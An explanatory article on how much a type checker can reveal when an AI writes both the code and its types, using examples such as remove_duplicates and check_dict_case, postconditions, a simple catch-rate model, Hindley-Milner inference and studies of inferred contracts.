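# Checking AI-generated code against types written by the same AI

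## Types, type checkers and who writes each side

A type is a set of possible values. Python's *Type system concepts*, part of the language's typing specification, defines `bool` as the set containing True and False, and `str` as the set of all Python strings. A type checker examines source code without running it and reports where the code uses a value in a way its type does not allow. For example, Python cannot add a number to a string, so a checker can use the types of two values to detect an invalid addition before the program runs.

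Languages such as Java and C++ require a type check before a program can run. Python and JavaScript do not, so programmers who want one use a separate tool. Python has mypy, and JavaScript has TypeScript, an extended form of the language whose compiler, tsc, checks types. A person used to write both the code and its types. AI coding tools now produce both from a request in ordinary English, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes "vibe coding", in which developers accept the result with little or no review. The type checker may then be one of the few things that examines the code, and it compares that code with types the same AI wrote.

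### Annotations, signatures and what a checker reports

Here is a small Python function with types:

```python
def greeting(name: str) -> str:
    return 'Hello ' + name
```

The top line is the function's type signature. The function takes one string and returns a string. `: str` and `-> str` are type annotations, and a type that an author writes this way is a declared type. Checkers also compute many types, called inferred types, from the code itself, so authors don't have to annotate every variable.

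mypy's *Getting started* uses this function to show what the tool catches. If some other line calls `greeting(3)`, mypy reports that argument 1 has the incompatible type "int" where it expected "str". If the author slips inside the function and types `*` instead of `+`, mypy reports that Python cannot multiply a string by a string. So the signature constrains the callers and the body at once, and an error means that some piece of code disagrees with it. The error does not settle which of the two is wrong. Perhaps the call is a mistake, or perhaps the function should have accepted numbers all along.

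TypeScript puts its annotations in much the same places:

```typescript
function dueNotice(title: string, due: Date): string {
  return title + " is due on " + due.toDateString();
}

dueNotice("Library book", Date());
```

Most readers miss the error here, but tsc rejects the last line: "Argument of type 'string' is not assignable to parameter of type 'Date'." TypeScript's *The Basics* explains that calling `Date()` in JavaScript returns a string, and that the programmer has to write `new Date()` to get a date. Type checkers are very good at catching this kind of mistake. They also catch misspelt names, missing arguments and functions the programmer forgot to call.

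A type checker takes as input the source files with their annotations, type information about the libraries the code uses, and some settings. It outputs a list of errors, and tsc prints nothing when there are none. The checker doesn't receive the user's request or a sample of the output the user wanted, and it doesn't run the program. The annotations have no effect at runtime, at least in TypeScript, because the compiler removes them. A program with type errors can still run. By default, tsc produces a runnable file even after reporting an error, and mypy's users can run their Python regardless of what it reports.

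Typing is optional in both languages. An author can annotate some functions and not others, and mypy by default skips the unannotated ones. An author can also give a value a special type, `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript, that stands for an unknown type and, in the words of TypeScript's *Everyday Types*, "disables all further type checking" on the value. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) lists strict checking as the default, so the compiler now reports an error when a value ends up as `any` because nobody gave it a type, but a human or an AI can still write `any` by hand. A report with no errors therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of the program has real types.

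### Two programs with one signature

Lahiri shows how much a short request can leave open with the example of asking an AI for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. The function could keep one copy of each number, turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could drop every number that occurs more than once, giving [1, 3, 4]. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues used the example earlier, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). They took it from HumanEval, a popular set of Python programming tasks, where the programmer wanted the second behavior.

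Both readings make for short programs:

```python
# Keep one copy of each number
def remove_duplicates(numbers: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

# Drop every repeated number
def remove_duplicates(numbers: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
```

Lahiri gives the body of the keep-one program as a typical AI answer to the request. The program is correct for a user who wanted one copy of each number, but wrong for the programmer who wrote the HumanEval task.

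The signatures are identical. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which studies how AI models handle ambiguous requests, likewise shows two implementations of this task with the same signature, from a list of integers to a list of integers. Both programs return a list of integers, so both pass the type checker. A function that sorted the list, returned it unchanged, or always returned an empty list would also pass. The TypeScript signature, `number[]` to `number[]`, is even looser. JavaScript has no separate type for integers, so a result containing 2.5 would satisfy it.

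To tell the two programs apart, a checker needs a statement about how the output depends on the input. A postcondition is such a statement: an assertion relating a function's input to its result, which must hold whenever the function finishes successfully. For a user who wants repeated numbers dropped, Lahiri gives a postcondition with two clauses. With the variables renamed, they are:

```python
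assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in output)
assert all(n in output for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The top line requires that every number in the output occur exactly once in the input. The keep-one program fails because its output contains 2, which occurs twice in the input. The bottom line requires that every number occurring once in the input appear in the output. Without this requirement, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

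This pair of clauses still allows some wrong outputs. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the list [4, 3, 1, 1] satisfies both clauses, although the order is wrong and the 1 appears twice. A postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for the keep-one reading, printed by Endres and colleagues, leaves a bigger gap. It requires only that the input and output contain the same number of distinct values, so a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. Either postcondition distinguishes the two programs above, but both are weak specifications, meaning that they require too little and so permit some wrong programs.

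### One scale from types to full specifications

A specification is a machine-checkable statement of what a program must do. On this definition a type signature is already a specification, only a simple one, and the distance between "returns a list of integers" and a full account of `remove_duplicates` is a matter of degree. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the general form as a formula. Let C be the program, P a precondition (what must be true of the input x) and Q a postcondition relating x to the output y. The program meets its specification if

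$$\forall x, y:\quad P(x) \;\wedge\; y = C(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; Q(x, y).$$

An ordinary signature fits this form. For `remove_duplicates`, P(x) is "x is a list of integers" and Q(x, y) is "y is a list of integers". This Q is so permissive because it does not depend on x and therefore accepts the same outputs for every input. Lahiri's postcondition uses x, and for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] it accepts only lists made up of 1, 3 and 4.

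Some type systems can specify more of a program's behaviour than those of Python and TypeScript. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes refinement types, which attach a condition to an ordinary type, such as a `PositiveInt` type whose values must be greater than zero. Dependent types go further and let a type refer to particular values. The signature of a matrix multiplication can then require the number of columns in the first matrix to equal the number of rows in the second, and a program that breaks this rule does not compile. In a language with dependent types, the whole postcondition for `remove_duplicates` could be part of the function's return type, which would make type checking more or less the same as proving the program correct.

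How strong a statement is and how a tool checks it are separate matters. The two Python assertions above are much stronger than the signature, but mypy does not try to prove them. Python checks them when the program runs, on whatever input it receives. Lahiri's version of the scale starts with tests, each of which covers a single input, such as requiring that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] yield [1, 3, 4]. Assertions like the ones above come next, followed by logical contracts in languages such as Dafny and Verus, where a program verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every possible input. The scale ends with specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough for a compiler to generate the code from it.

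Most software has only weak specifications, such as type signatures, in large part because stronger ones take more effort to write. A signature takes a few seconds, while *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and much harder to write than the application. That effort also makes it tempting to let AI write the specifications.

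### Three artefacts and their possible authors

When someone asks an AI for a program, there is the intent, which is what that person wants the program to do, the declared types or a fuller specification, and the code. A type checker or program verifier compares the code with the types or specification. No tool can compare the code, types or specification directly with the intent, because the intent is in the person's head and the written request may describe it only roughly, as "remove duplicates" did. Lahiri says that only the user can tell whether a specification is correct. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) likewise complains that verification pipelines are built to establish that an implementation meets its specification and offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what was meant.

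The intent always belongs to the person, but the types and the code can come from different sources. "Generator" here means any AI model or agent that writes the code, and often the types or specification too. In the simplest case, a generator writes the signature and body together in one pass. It can also work in separate passes. Nair and colleagues describe a pipeline in which AI turns the request into a specification, writes code to satisfy it, then looks for a proof that the code does so. The steps in such a pipeline can use different models, so one generator could write the specification and another the code.

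What an author has read before writing also matters. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), AI models wrote specifications for 500 correct programs after seeing the request and the code, the request and only the function's signature, or the code alone. A model that sees only the code can only guess the program's purpose from it.

People can take part at several points. *FlowCheck* (2026) presents a tool for people who build web apps by prompting an AI, with a deliberately simple language for rules about what the app's users can see and do. Either the person or an AI can write the rules, and the tool analyses them in the same way. Type checkers also treat annotations the same whoever wrote them, and mypy has no setting for authorship. A person can also approve tests instead of writing them. In TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, the AI drafts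 several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they produce different outputs. It then shows the user a proposed test and asks whether the result is right. For `remove_duplicates`, the user's verdict on a proposed answer for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] would show which reading they had in mind.

The table sets out the main arrangements.

| Who writes the types or specification | Who writes the code | Example |
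|---|---|---|
| A generator, in the same pass as the code | The same generator | One reply to "remove duplicates" containing both signature and body |
| A generator, in a separate pass | The same generator | The pipeline in Nair and colleagues, with one model doing every step |
| A generator | A different generator | One company's model writes the postcondition and another company's model writes the function |
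| A generator, with a person approving | A generator | The tests that TiCoder puts to its users, as described by Lahiri |
| A person | A generator | A *FlowCheck* user who writes the rules for an AI-built app |
| A generator | A person | GPT-4's postconditions for old bugs in Java projects, in Endres and colleagues |

A slip is an error made in one place that leaves the code and types in disagreement. For example, the signature of `remove_duplicates` might declare a list while the body returns a set. The checker reports a slip no matter who wrote the code and the types. A misreading, by contrast, is a wrong understanding of the request, and it can affect everything its author writes afterwards. A generator that takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy" can write both a program and a postcondition that keep one copy. The two will agree, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

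A check is independent if its errors are not correlated with the errors of the thing it checks. It is still an open question which rows of the table provide such a check. Using a separate pass or a different model may be enough to keep errors in the types from being correlated with errors in the code. If it is not, a person has to write or review the signatures, the types or the specification, and it is unclear how much of that work people can do well when AI produces code far faster than they can read it.

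## What it shows when a program passes its own types

When a generator writes both the code and its types, each of them can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reprint a GPT-3.5 program that can illustrate all of them. The task was to write a function that takes a dictionary, Python's table of keys and values, and returns True if the keys are all lower-case strings or all upper-case strings. Otherwise it should return False. GPT-3.5's program calls the string method `islower` on the keys, so it crashes when it reaches a key that is an integer. This is a shortened version with type annotations added:

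```python
def check_dict_case(d: dict[str, str]) -> bool:
    if not d:
        return False
    return all(k.islower() for k in d) or all(k.isupper() for k in d)
```

A declared type is right here if it follows from a correct reading of the request. The keys can be strings or integers, so `dict[str, str]` is wrong because it allows only string keys. Correct code would check that a key is a string before calling `islower`.

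| Code | Key type | What mypy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (strings or integers) | Nothing |
| Wrong | Right (strings or integers) | Integers have no `islower` method |
| Right | Wrong (strings only) | Nothing in the function, but an error at any call that passes an integer key |
| Wrong | Wrong (strings only) | Nothing in the function, but an error at any call that passes an integer key |

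When the key type is wrong, mypy gives the same output for the working program and the crashing one, because it checks calls against the signature, not the body. A call with an integer key would produce an error that could alert someone to the problem, but a generator that assumed string keys throughout is unlikely to have written such a call. The integer is more likely to come from a file or a user at runtime, when Python does not enforce annotations.

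Even correct types don't guarantee that the checker will report an error in wrong code. A function that always returned False would be wrong, but it would pass with either key type. So the checker can report no errors in all four combinations of right or wrong code and right or wrong types.

### Slips and misreadings

In the dictionary example, mypy reports an error when the generator declares the keys as strings or integers but mistakenly writes a body that handles only strings. The function passes if the generator misread the request and wrote both the types and the body for string keys only.

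Generators do make slips. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust, written by seven AI models, that did not compile or crashed when run. The compiler rejected 52,669 of them. Every model, including larger commercial ones such as GPT-4.1-mini, produced undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches. Of the programs that did not compile, 23,416 were in Rust, which has the strictest compile-time checks of the four languages, and 6,996 were in Java. These models are well behind the current ones and had no compiler feedback while writing, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a coding agent slips today.

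The study left out programs that ran but gave the wrong output, on the grounds that judging them requires knowing what each program was supposed to do and is too subjective to do reliably at this scale. A type checker also can't determine whether a program does what it was supposed to do.

Gao and colleagues describe a misreading in a generated smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. A lease agreement gave its amounts in US dollars, but the generated program treated them all as Ether, a cryptocurrency. If the code declares amounts as plain integers, the type checker cannot distinguish dollars from Ether. Defining a separate type for each currency would let it do so, but a generator that misreads the lease this way will declare the amounts as Ether, and the program will still pass.

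Misreadings also seem to be harder for people to deal with, so the checker helps most with errors that people already find easy. In a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that Gao and colleagues summarise, respondents found syntax errors and other low-level bugs the easiest to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, and they rated misunderstandings the hardest kind of bug to fix.

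### How many functions fit a type

One way to see how much a type leaves open is to count the functions that have it. The count covers only total functions, which return a result for every input, and treats two programs as the same function if they give the same output for every input. If the input type has *m* values and the output type has *n*, each input can go to any of *n* outputs, so there are $n^m$ functions.

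There are $2^2 = 4$ functions from boolean to boolean. One returns its input, one negates it, one always returns True and one always returns False. If a user asks for negation and the generator writes any of the other three, the program still passes the type check.

The number of functions with a given type grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs and outputs. There are seven lists of at most two booleans, but $7^7 = 823{,}543$ functions from those lists to those lists. For lists of integers, the number of functions is infinite, because for every integer n, the function that ignores its input and returns [n] has the type "list of integers to list of integers".

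Some types allow very few functions. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, studied polymorphic types, which have to work for every type. The simplest is "for every type *a*, *a* to *a*", or ∀*a*. *a* → *a*, which Python writes like this:

```python
def f[T](x: T) -> T:
```

Exactly one total function has this type, and it is the one that returns its input unchanged. Intuitively, `f` knows nothing about the type of `x`, so it can't compute a new value of that type and has to return the one it received. Wadler showed that a polymorphic type implies a law that every function of that type obeys. For this type, the law is that for any function *g* from one type to another,

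$$g(f(x)) = f(g(x)).$$

Let *g* be a function that always returns a fixed value *v*. Then the left side is *v* and the right side is *f*(*v*), so *f*(*v*) = *v*. Since *v* could be any value of any type, *f* returns every value unchanged.

A program that passes this type is correct if the user wanted the identity function. *Parametricity*, a textbook chapter that proves the same result, connects it to a common experience among functional programmers that "if the types are correct, then the program is correct." The chapter attributes this to polymorphic types, which can rule out so many programs that any program left is more likely to be the intended one.

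Both results are about small theoretical languages in which every function terminates. Wadler notes that the laws become weaker once a language allows unbounded recursion. A Python function with the signature above could also raise an exception, loop forever or use `Any` to bypass the type checker.

Polymorphic types don't solve the problem with `remove_duplicates` either. A polymorphic version could take a function that compares two elements and a list, and return a list. Wadler uses this type as an example and points out that it fits both a sorting function and a function that removes adjacent duplicates. It does exclude some programs that `list[int]` to `list[int]` allows, such as one that always returns `[0]`, because the result can only contain elements from the input. But it still allows both a function that keeps one copy of each element and a function that drops every element that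 appears more than once.

How much a passed type check shows depends on how many of the wrong programs that generators actually write would be rejected by the type. The counts above are not probabilities of error, because generators do not pick at random from the functions a type allows. They would never write most of the 823,543 functions in the example.

### The share of wrong programs that the checker catches

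Suppose a generator has written a batch of wrong programs. Let *e* be the share of them that a correct type would exclude. The checker can catch one of these only if the declared type excludes it too. Let *s* be the chance that it does not, either because the declared type shares the program's error or because it is too loose. The checker then catches a fraction 1 − *s* of the excludable programs, so

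$$\text{share of wrong programs caught} = e \times (1 - s).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 programs are wrong and *e* = 0.3, so a correct type would exclude 30 of them. *s* = 0.8 could stand for types the same generator wrote along with the code, and *s* = 0.1 for types a careful person wrote from the request.

| | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 6 | 27 |
| Missed because the declared type shares the error or is too loose | 24 | 3 |
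| Missed because even a correct type allows the program | 70 | 70 |

Better types catch 21 more wrong programs in this example, but 70 pass either way.

These numbers also determine how much a pass should raise confidence that a program is right. Suppose the generator also wrote 100 right programs, and all of them pass. A program then has a 50% chance of being right before the check. Passing raises that chance to 52% (100 in 194) when *s* = 0.8, and to 58% (100 in 173) when *s* = 0.1.

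The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The checker enforces the declared types everywhere, with no `Any` and no unannotated functions.
- *s* is the chance among the excludable programs only. An average over all wrong programs could be quite different.
- The programs stay the same while the types change. In practice, a generator that receives someone else's types may write different code.
- There are no lucky catches, in which a mistake in the declared type happens to exclude a wrong program that the correct type would allow.
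- "Caught" means reported. Somebody still has to fix the code, and not loosen the type until the error disappears.

No study measures *e* exactly, but *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about it. The paper, which tested open models of up to 34 billion parameters, puts logical errors at about 78% of incorrect programs from modern code models. A program with a logical error runs but doesn't turn the input into the output that the prompt asked for. *CodeTD* concludes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, is of little help. In its tests, Pylint, a static analysis tool for Python, was barely better than chance at telling DeepSeek-Coder's right programs from its wrong ones, scoring 54.7 on the HumanEval tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Pylint is not a full type checker, and a correct return type would exclude some logical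 errors, so the remaining 22% isn't a strict upper limit on *e*, but it does make a high value unlikely for short, self-contained tasks like these.

The share can be higher for code that relies on libraries. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) ran mypy and Pyright, another Python type checker, on programs by six older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The checkers compared the programs with library type information that the models had not written, so a model's misreading could not have affected those types. Pyright flagged between 55% and 70% of the faulty programs on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, and between 16% and 41% on the more varied BigCodeBench.

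These figures probably overstate *e*, because many of the flags had nothing to do with the actual fault. On BigCodeBench, about two thirds of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged were fine. In a hand-examined sample of programs that misused a library, the two checkers together had flagged 23% of the BigCodeBench programs, but only 10% for the right reason. For DS-1000 the figures were 56.7% and 37.6%.

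As generators improve, *e* may well fall. If they make fewer slips, a larger share of the remaining wrong programs will come from misreadings and logical errors, which an ordinary type is less likely to exclude.

### Applying the formula to `remove_duplicates`

Suppose the user wants to remove every number that appears more than once, but the generator's program keeps one copy of each. The correct signature allows both the intended program and the generated one, so *e* is 0 for this error and the value of *s* makes no difference. A person who understood the request perfectly would write the same signature as the generator.

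A postcondition can exclude the wrong program, so *e* can be 1. But a generator that has misread the request might write this postcondition:

```python
assert set(output) == set(numbers)
assert len(output) == len(set(output))
```

The top line requires the output to contain the same values as the input, and the bottom line forbids repeats. This is a much stronger check than the signature. It fails if the function returns an empty list, returns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] unchanged or adds a number that wasn't in the input. But the keep-one program passes, because the postcondition contains the same error as the program. The checker would reject the program the user wanted, because its output, [1, 3, 4], lacks the 2.

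Proving the postcondition for every possible input would not help, because the keep-one program does satisfy it. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) assembled 182 cases in which a specification in the Dafny language did not match its English requirement. Dafny's verifier accepted all of them.

The AI may misread the request in only the code or only the types. In the example from Endres and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading of the same ambiguous description. If the code follows one reading and the postcondition the other, the check fails, and the user finds out that the request was ambiguous. A loose postcondition removes the chance of such a failure, even when nothing has been misread. Endres and colleagues give the extreme case, the postcondition `true`, which every program satisfies.

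The stronger a specification is, the more it matters that it is independent of the code. Suppose postconditions raise *e* from 0.3 to 0.9 in the invented example. The check then catches 18 of the 100 wrong programs when *s* = 0.8 and 81 when *s* = 0.1. That is a difference of 63 programs, up from 21 when *e* was 0.3.

Having a person write one side doesn't bring *s* to zero either. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes a developer's test and a model's code that both omit an edge case, such as an empty input, so the test passes even though the code is broken.

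### What self-written types are good for

Self-written types can still catch slips that are hard to find by reading a large program. If a generator writes 50 calls to a function and swaps a string and a date in one of them, the checker will find that call in seconds.

Part of the check is also independent of the generator, because the checker compares the code with the types of the libraries it uses, which someone else usually wrote. The models that Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of their responses, and static analysis detected between 14% and 85% of these cases, depending on the model and the tasks.

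Fixing such errors helps programs run more than it helps them produce correct results. In the same study, another model, o3-mini, tried to repair faulty programs using Pyright's reports. The share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran without an error rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, while the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

Self-written types also show a reader what the generator assumed. The signature of `check_dict_case` declares that every key is a string, and a user who knows that some keys are integers can spot the mistake without reading the body. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe BigCodeBench tasks that mention only a "dataset". Models wrote code for a dataframe, a kind of table, when the task called for a NumPy array. A signature containing `DataFrame` would make that misreading visible, even though the checker would accept the code.

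Types can expose a generator's wrong assumption only if the assumption appears in them and they are read by somebody who knows what they should be. The signature of `remove_duplicates` doesn't show which interpretation the generator chose. The postcondition it wrote does, because it requires every number in the input to appear in the output, and a user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely could object.

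## Types inferred from the code and types declared by an author

In the examples so far, a person or a generator declared the types. A checker can also infer a function's type from its body, and in languages such as ML and Haskell it can do so for most programs without annotations. The standard method is Hindley–Milner type inference, which J. Roger Hindley and Robin Milner discovered independently. An inferred type has no author who could have misread the request, but it depends entirely on the code, which limits the errors it can reveal.

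### Inferring a type step by step

This function applies `f` to `x`, then to the result. It is written in Python for familiarity, although mypy doesn't infer parameter types this way.

```python
def twice(f, x):
    return f(f(x))
```

The method gives each part of the function a fresh type variable, which stands for a type that the checker hasn't determined yet. It then records what each call requires.

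| Part of the code | Type | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| `f` | *a* | |
| `x` | *b* | |
| `f(x)` | *c* | *a* = *b* → *c* |
| `f(f(x))` | *d* | *a* = *c* → *d* |

The inner call passes `x` to `f`, so `f` must be a function that takes a *b* and returns some type *c*. The outer call passes that result back to `f`, so `f` must also take a *c*.

The next step is unification, which looks for substitutions that make both sides of every equation the same. Both constraints describe *a*, so *b* → *c* must equal *c* → *d*. Two function types are equal only if their inputs match and their outputs match, which gives *b* = *c* and *c* = *d*. Only one variable is left, and the type is

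$$\texttt{twice} : \forall b.\; (b \to b,\; b) \to b.$$

`twice` works for any type *b*, as long as `f` takes a *b* and returns a *b*. Replacing *b* with a particular type gives an instance of the type of `twice`, such as (int → int, int) → int.

Damas and Milner (1982), in *Principal type-schemes for functional programs*, proved that if an expression in the core of ML has a type, their Algorithm W finds its most general type, or principal type. Every other type the expression could have is an instance of that one. Algorithm W unifies types as it goes instead of collecting all the equations first, but the result is the same.

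Type inference can fail, for example if a function's body adds a string to a number. The checker then reports an error, even though the author declared no types. Inference thus catches contradictions between two parts of the code, or between the code and the libraries it uses. It can't find a contradiction between a function's body and its inferred type, because the type is derived from the body.

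### Declaration as redundancy

Suppose an author wants a function `apply(f, x)` that calls `f` once, but writes `f(f(x))` by mistake. Inference gives this function the same type as `twice` and reports no error. Now suppose the author also declares the type that `apply` should have:

$$\texttt{apply} : \forall a, b.\; (a \to b,\; a) \to b.$$

The checker rejects the function because the declaration allows `f` to return a different type from the one it takes, and the body works only if the two types are the same.

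The checker misses the opposite mistake. If the author wants `twice` and declares its type but writes `f(x)`, the body's principal type is the type of `apply`. The declared type is an instance of that type, with *a* and *b* equal, so the checker accepts the declaration. A Hindley–Milner system accepts a declared type exactly when it is the body's principal type or an instance of it, so a declaration catches an error only when the body can't have the declared type.

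The declaration of `apply` is redundant because the checker could have computed a type without it, but this redundancy makes it a check on the code. The US Department of Defense asked for such redundancy in *Steelman*, its 1978 requirements for the language that became Ada, which was to require "some redundant, but not duplicative, specifications in programs." One reading is that a redundant specification could disagree with the code, while a duplicative one only copies it.

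People also write specifications that repeat the code. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) examined 90 open-source C# projects and found that 18% of the postconditions repeated an assignment or a return expression from the code. Such a postcondition might catch a later change, but it can't show that the original code was wrong.

### When a generator writes the declaration

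A generator's type declaration can disagree with the code only if something other than the code influenced the declaration. Whether that happens depends on which of the two the generator writes first. The function `check_dict_case` shows why the order matters. It crashed on integer keys because GPT-3.5 wrote it as if every key were a string.

If the generator writes the types first, from the request alone, it has some chance of getting them right, because the request mentioned a dictionary without saying that all its keys were strings. A mistake in the body can't affect the types, because the body doesn't exist yet. However, a generator that has declared string keys will probably write code for string keys. To prevent this, two generators would have to write the types and the body from the request without seeing each other's work, and both might still misread the request.

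Types that a language model writes in the same pass as the code fall between inferred types and types declared by an author. The model produces text from left to right, so it writes a Python function's signature before its body. But if it has already planned the function around string keys, it will write both to match, and the type check can then catch only slips in carrying out that plan.

If the generator adds the types after writing the code, it infers from `k.islower()` that `k` is a string and writes `dict[str, str]`, much as an inference algorithm would. The new signature repeats the code's error, so the checker doesn't report it.

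Adding types to existing code is an attractive use of AI because so much of that code has none. *Getting Python Types Right with RIGHTTYPER* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) cites a study of almost ten thousand popular Python repositories, of which only 7% used any type annotations. Even in those, only about 8% of function arguments and return types were annotated.

Unlike real inference, adding types afterwards can produce incorrect annotations. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger give the example of a function `add(a, b)` that returns `a + b`, which a program calls once with two floating-point numbers and once with two strings. MonkeyType, a tool that records types while a program runs, annotates both parameters as `float | str`. mypy then reports an error even though the code is correct, because this signature also allows adding a number to a string. RightTyper, their own tool, detects that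 both arguments always have the same type and uses a type variable instead. This annotation is better, but it still describes what the program did.

The comparison with inference isn't exact, because a generator that reads the code may also read comments that describe the intent. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich, 2026) presents a tool for Eiffel, a language in which programmers write contracts (preconditions, postconditions and similar conditions) as part of the code. One command has an AI model add contracts to a method that already has a body, using a prompt that includes the body and a comment where the user can leave hints. Another command rewrites the body without changing the contracts, and a third lets the model change both.

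Schena and colleagues tested how well models repair bodies against fixed contracts, using 539 buggy programs whose contracts were correct. The models fixed 76% to 95% of the bugs, depending on the model and the prompt. These results provide little evidence about the other two commands, where the model itself can write a wrong contract.

### Contracts written by programmers and inferred from runs

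*A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) measured how far declared and inferred contracts overlap in 25 Eiffel classes, from sources that included widely used libraries and student code. The inferred contracts came from Daikon, a tool that checks a list of possible patterns, such as "x is never negative", against a program's runs and keeps those that held every time. Eiffel suited the comparison because its programmers already write contracts.

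Daikon produced more than 19,500 clauses, about a third of them incorrect or irrelevant. It still found about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but it recovered only about 60% of the programmers' own clauses. Daikon can miss a clause because the runs violated it or because it has no pattern for it, so the missing clauses are not a count of errors the programmers would have caught. Polikarpova and colleagues also note that programmers' contracts are usually partial and sometimes wrong.

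Schiller and colleagues come closest to a replication. They ran Daikon on four of the 90 C# projects they studied and compared the kinds of clause it inferred with those the developers had written. Across all 90 projects, 73% of the 43,823 developer-written clauses only checked that data was present, for example that a value was not null. The inferred clauses contained more detail specific to the application, after the researchers excluded the many that stated that a method leaves something unchanged. The exception was a graph library with unusually thorough contracts, where many of the inferred clauses were less expressive than the developer's.

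Estimates of how many inferred clauses are incorrect or uninteresting vary widely. Schiller and colleagues attribute most of the uninteresting clauses in the 2009 study to the software that connected Daikon to Eiffel. They also cite earlier work by Nimmer and Ernst in which fewer than 10% of clauses were incorrect. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) cites an analysis by Kim and Petersen that found Daikon's output mostly trivial or incorrect. The quality of the program runs is one reason for the differences. Schiller and colleagues ran a news reader with a single username and password, which they give as an example of why Daikon inferred so many clauses that fix a value to a constant. *EvoSpex* (2021), which presents a rival tool, found that Daikon's assertions could hold throughout a test suite but fail on a larger range of inputs.

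Inference seems to work better when it has some human input. In *Inferring Better Contracts*, Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011) started from simple contracts that programmers had written and inferred 75% of the complete contracts.

More properties don't necessarily help to find bugs. *SemLoc* (2026) compared two sources of properties for locating the faulty line in a program. Daikon inferred an average of 78.0 properties per program from the tests that passed, while AI models wrote an average of 3.4. The faulty line ranked first in 32.2% of programs with the AI-written properties, compared with 3.8% with Daikon's, and combining the two gave worse results than using the AI-written ones alone. *SemLoc* attributes the gap to the models stating what the code should compute, whereas Daikon could only generalise from what the code had done. However, the models also saw the failing tests, which gave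 them an advantage because a failing test contains information about what the code should do.

Meyer (2009) wrote in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines* that "one may question whether it makes any sense at all" to infer contracts from programs. It makes little sense to check a program against a contract inferred from it, because if the program did the wrong thing in every observed run, the contract will require the wrong thing.

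### When an inferred type is a surprise

An inferred type can still reveal an error to someone who reads it. Koenig, in *An anecdote about ML type inference*, describes writing a sorting function while learning ML. In Python notation, it looked like this:

```python
def sort(items):
    if items == []:
        return []
    left, right = split(items)
    return merge(sort(left), sort(right))
```

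`split` divides a list of any type into two, and `merge` combines two sorted lists of integers. Koenig expected the sorting function to have the type "list of integers to list of integers". The compiler accepted the program, but inferred the type "list of *a* to list of integers", for any type *a*. No sorting function can turn a list of strings into a list of integers, so Koenig first thought the compiler had a bug.

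The bug was in `sort`. Splitting a one-element list gives a one-element list and an empty list, so `sort` calls itself on a one-element list again and never finishes. This also affected the inferred type. The result must be a list of integers, because `merge` returns one, but the input can be any list, because `split` accepts any list. The only case that finishes without calling `merge` returns an empty list, so no element gets from the input to the output, and nothing requires their element types to match. Koenig fixed the function by adding a case that returns a one-element list unchanged, and the compiler then inferred the expected type.

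Declaring the expected type would have hidden this clue. "List of integers to list of integers" is an instance of the type that the compiler inferred, so by Damas and Milner's result the compiler would have accepted it. Koenig noticed the problem by comparing the two types more strictly than a checker does. A reader of generated ML or Haskell code who knows what type to expect can make the same comparison by deleting a function's signature and looking at the type the compiler infers.

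Ellis (2021), in *detecting infinite loop with type inference*, discusses the same program in Haskell and suggests letting `merge` work on any type that has an ordering. `sort` then has the type of a function from lists of *b* to lists of *a*, which makes it more obvious that the output never contains anything from the input.

Inferred types can also draw attention to changes. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020), a paper on detecting library updates that break other people's code, points out that any change in an inferred specification implies a possibly relevant change in the implementation. If an agent edits a function and its inferred type changes, a reviewer has a reason to look at the edit. But a function's behavior can change while its inferred type stays the same, as happens when an agent replaces the keep-one version of `remove_duplicates` with the other version.

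### Developers and `any`

Readers can't use types this way if they misjudge which ones the checker inferred. Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and colleagues (2025) screened software developers for a study of a TypeScript debugging tool. Fifty-two candidates reported writing at least 1,000 lines of TypeScript and correctly picked out the one TypeScript program among four. They then read another program and had to select every true statement from a list about its types. Only 11 got the whole list right.

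Most of the difficulties involved `any`. TypeScript infers a type for a local variable that has no annotation, but it treats a function parameter with no annotation as `any`. Developers may expect it to infer both. Some candidates made the simpler mistake of confusing an object containing a string with a string.

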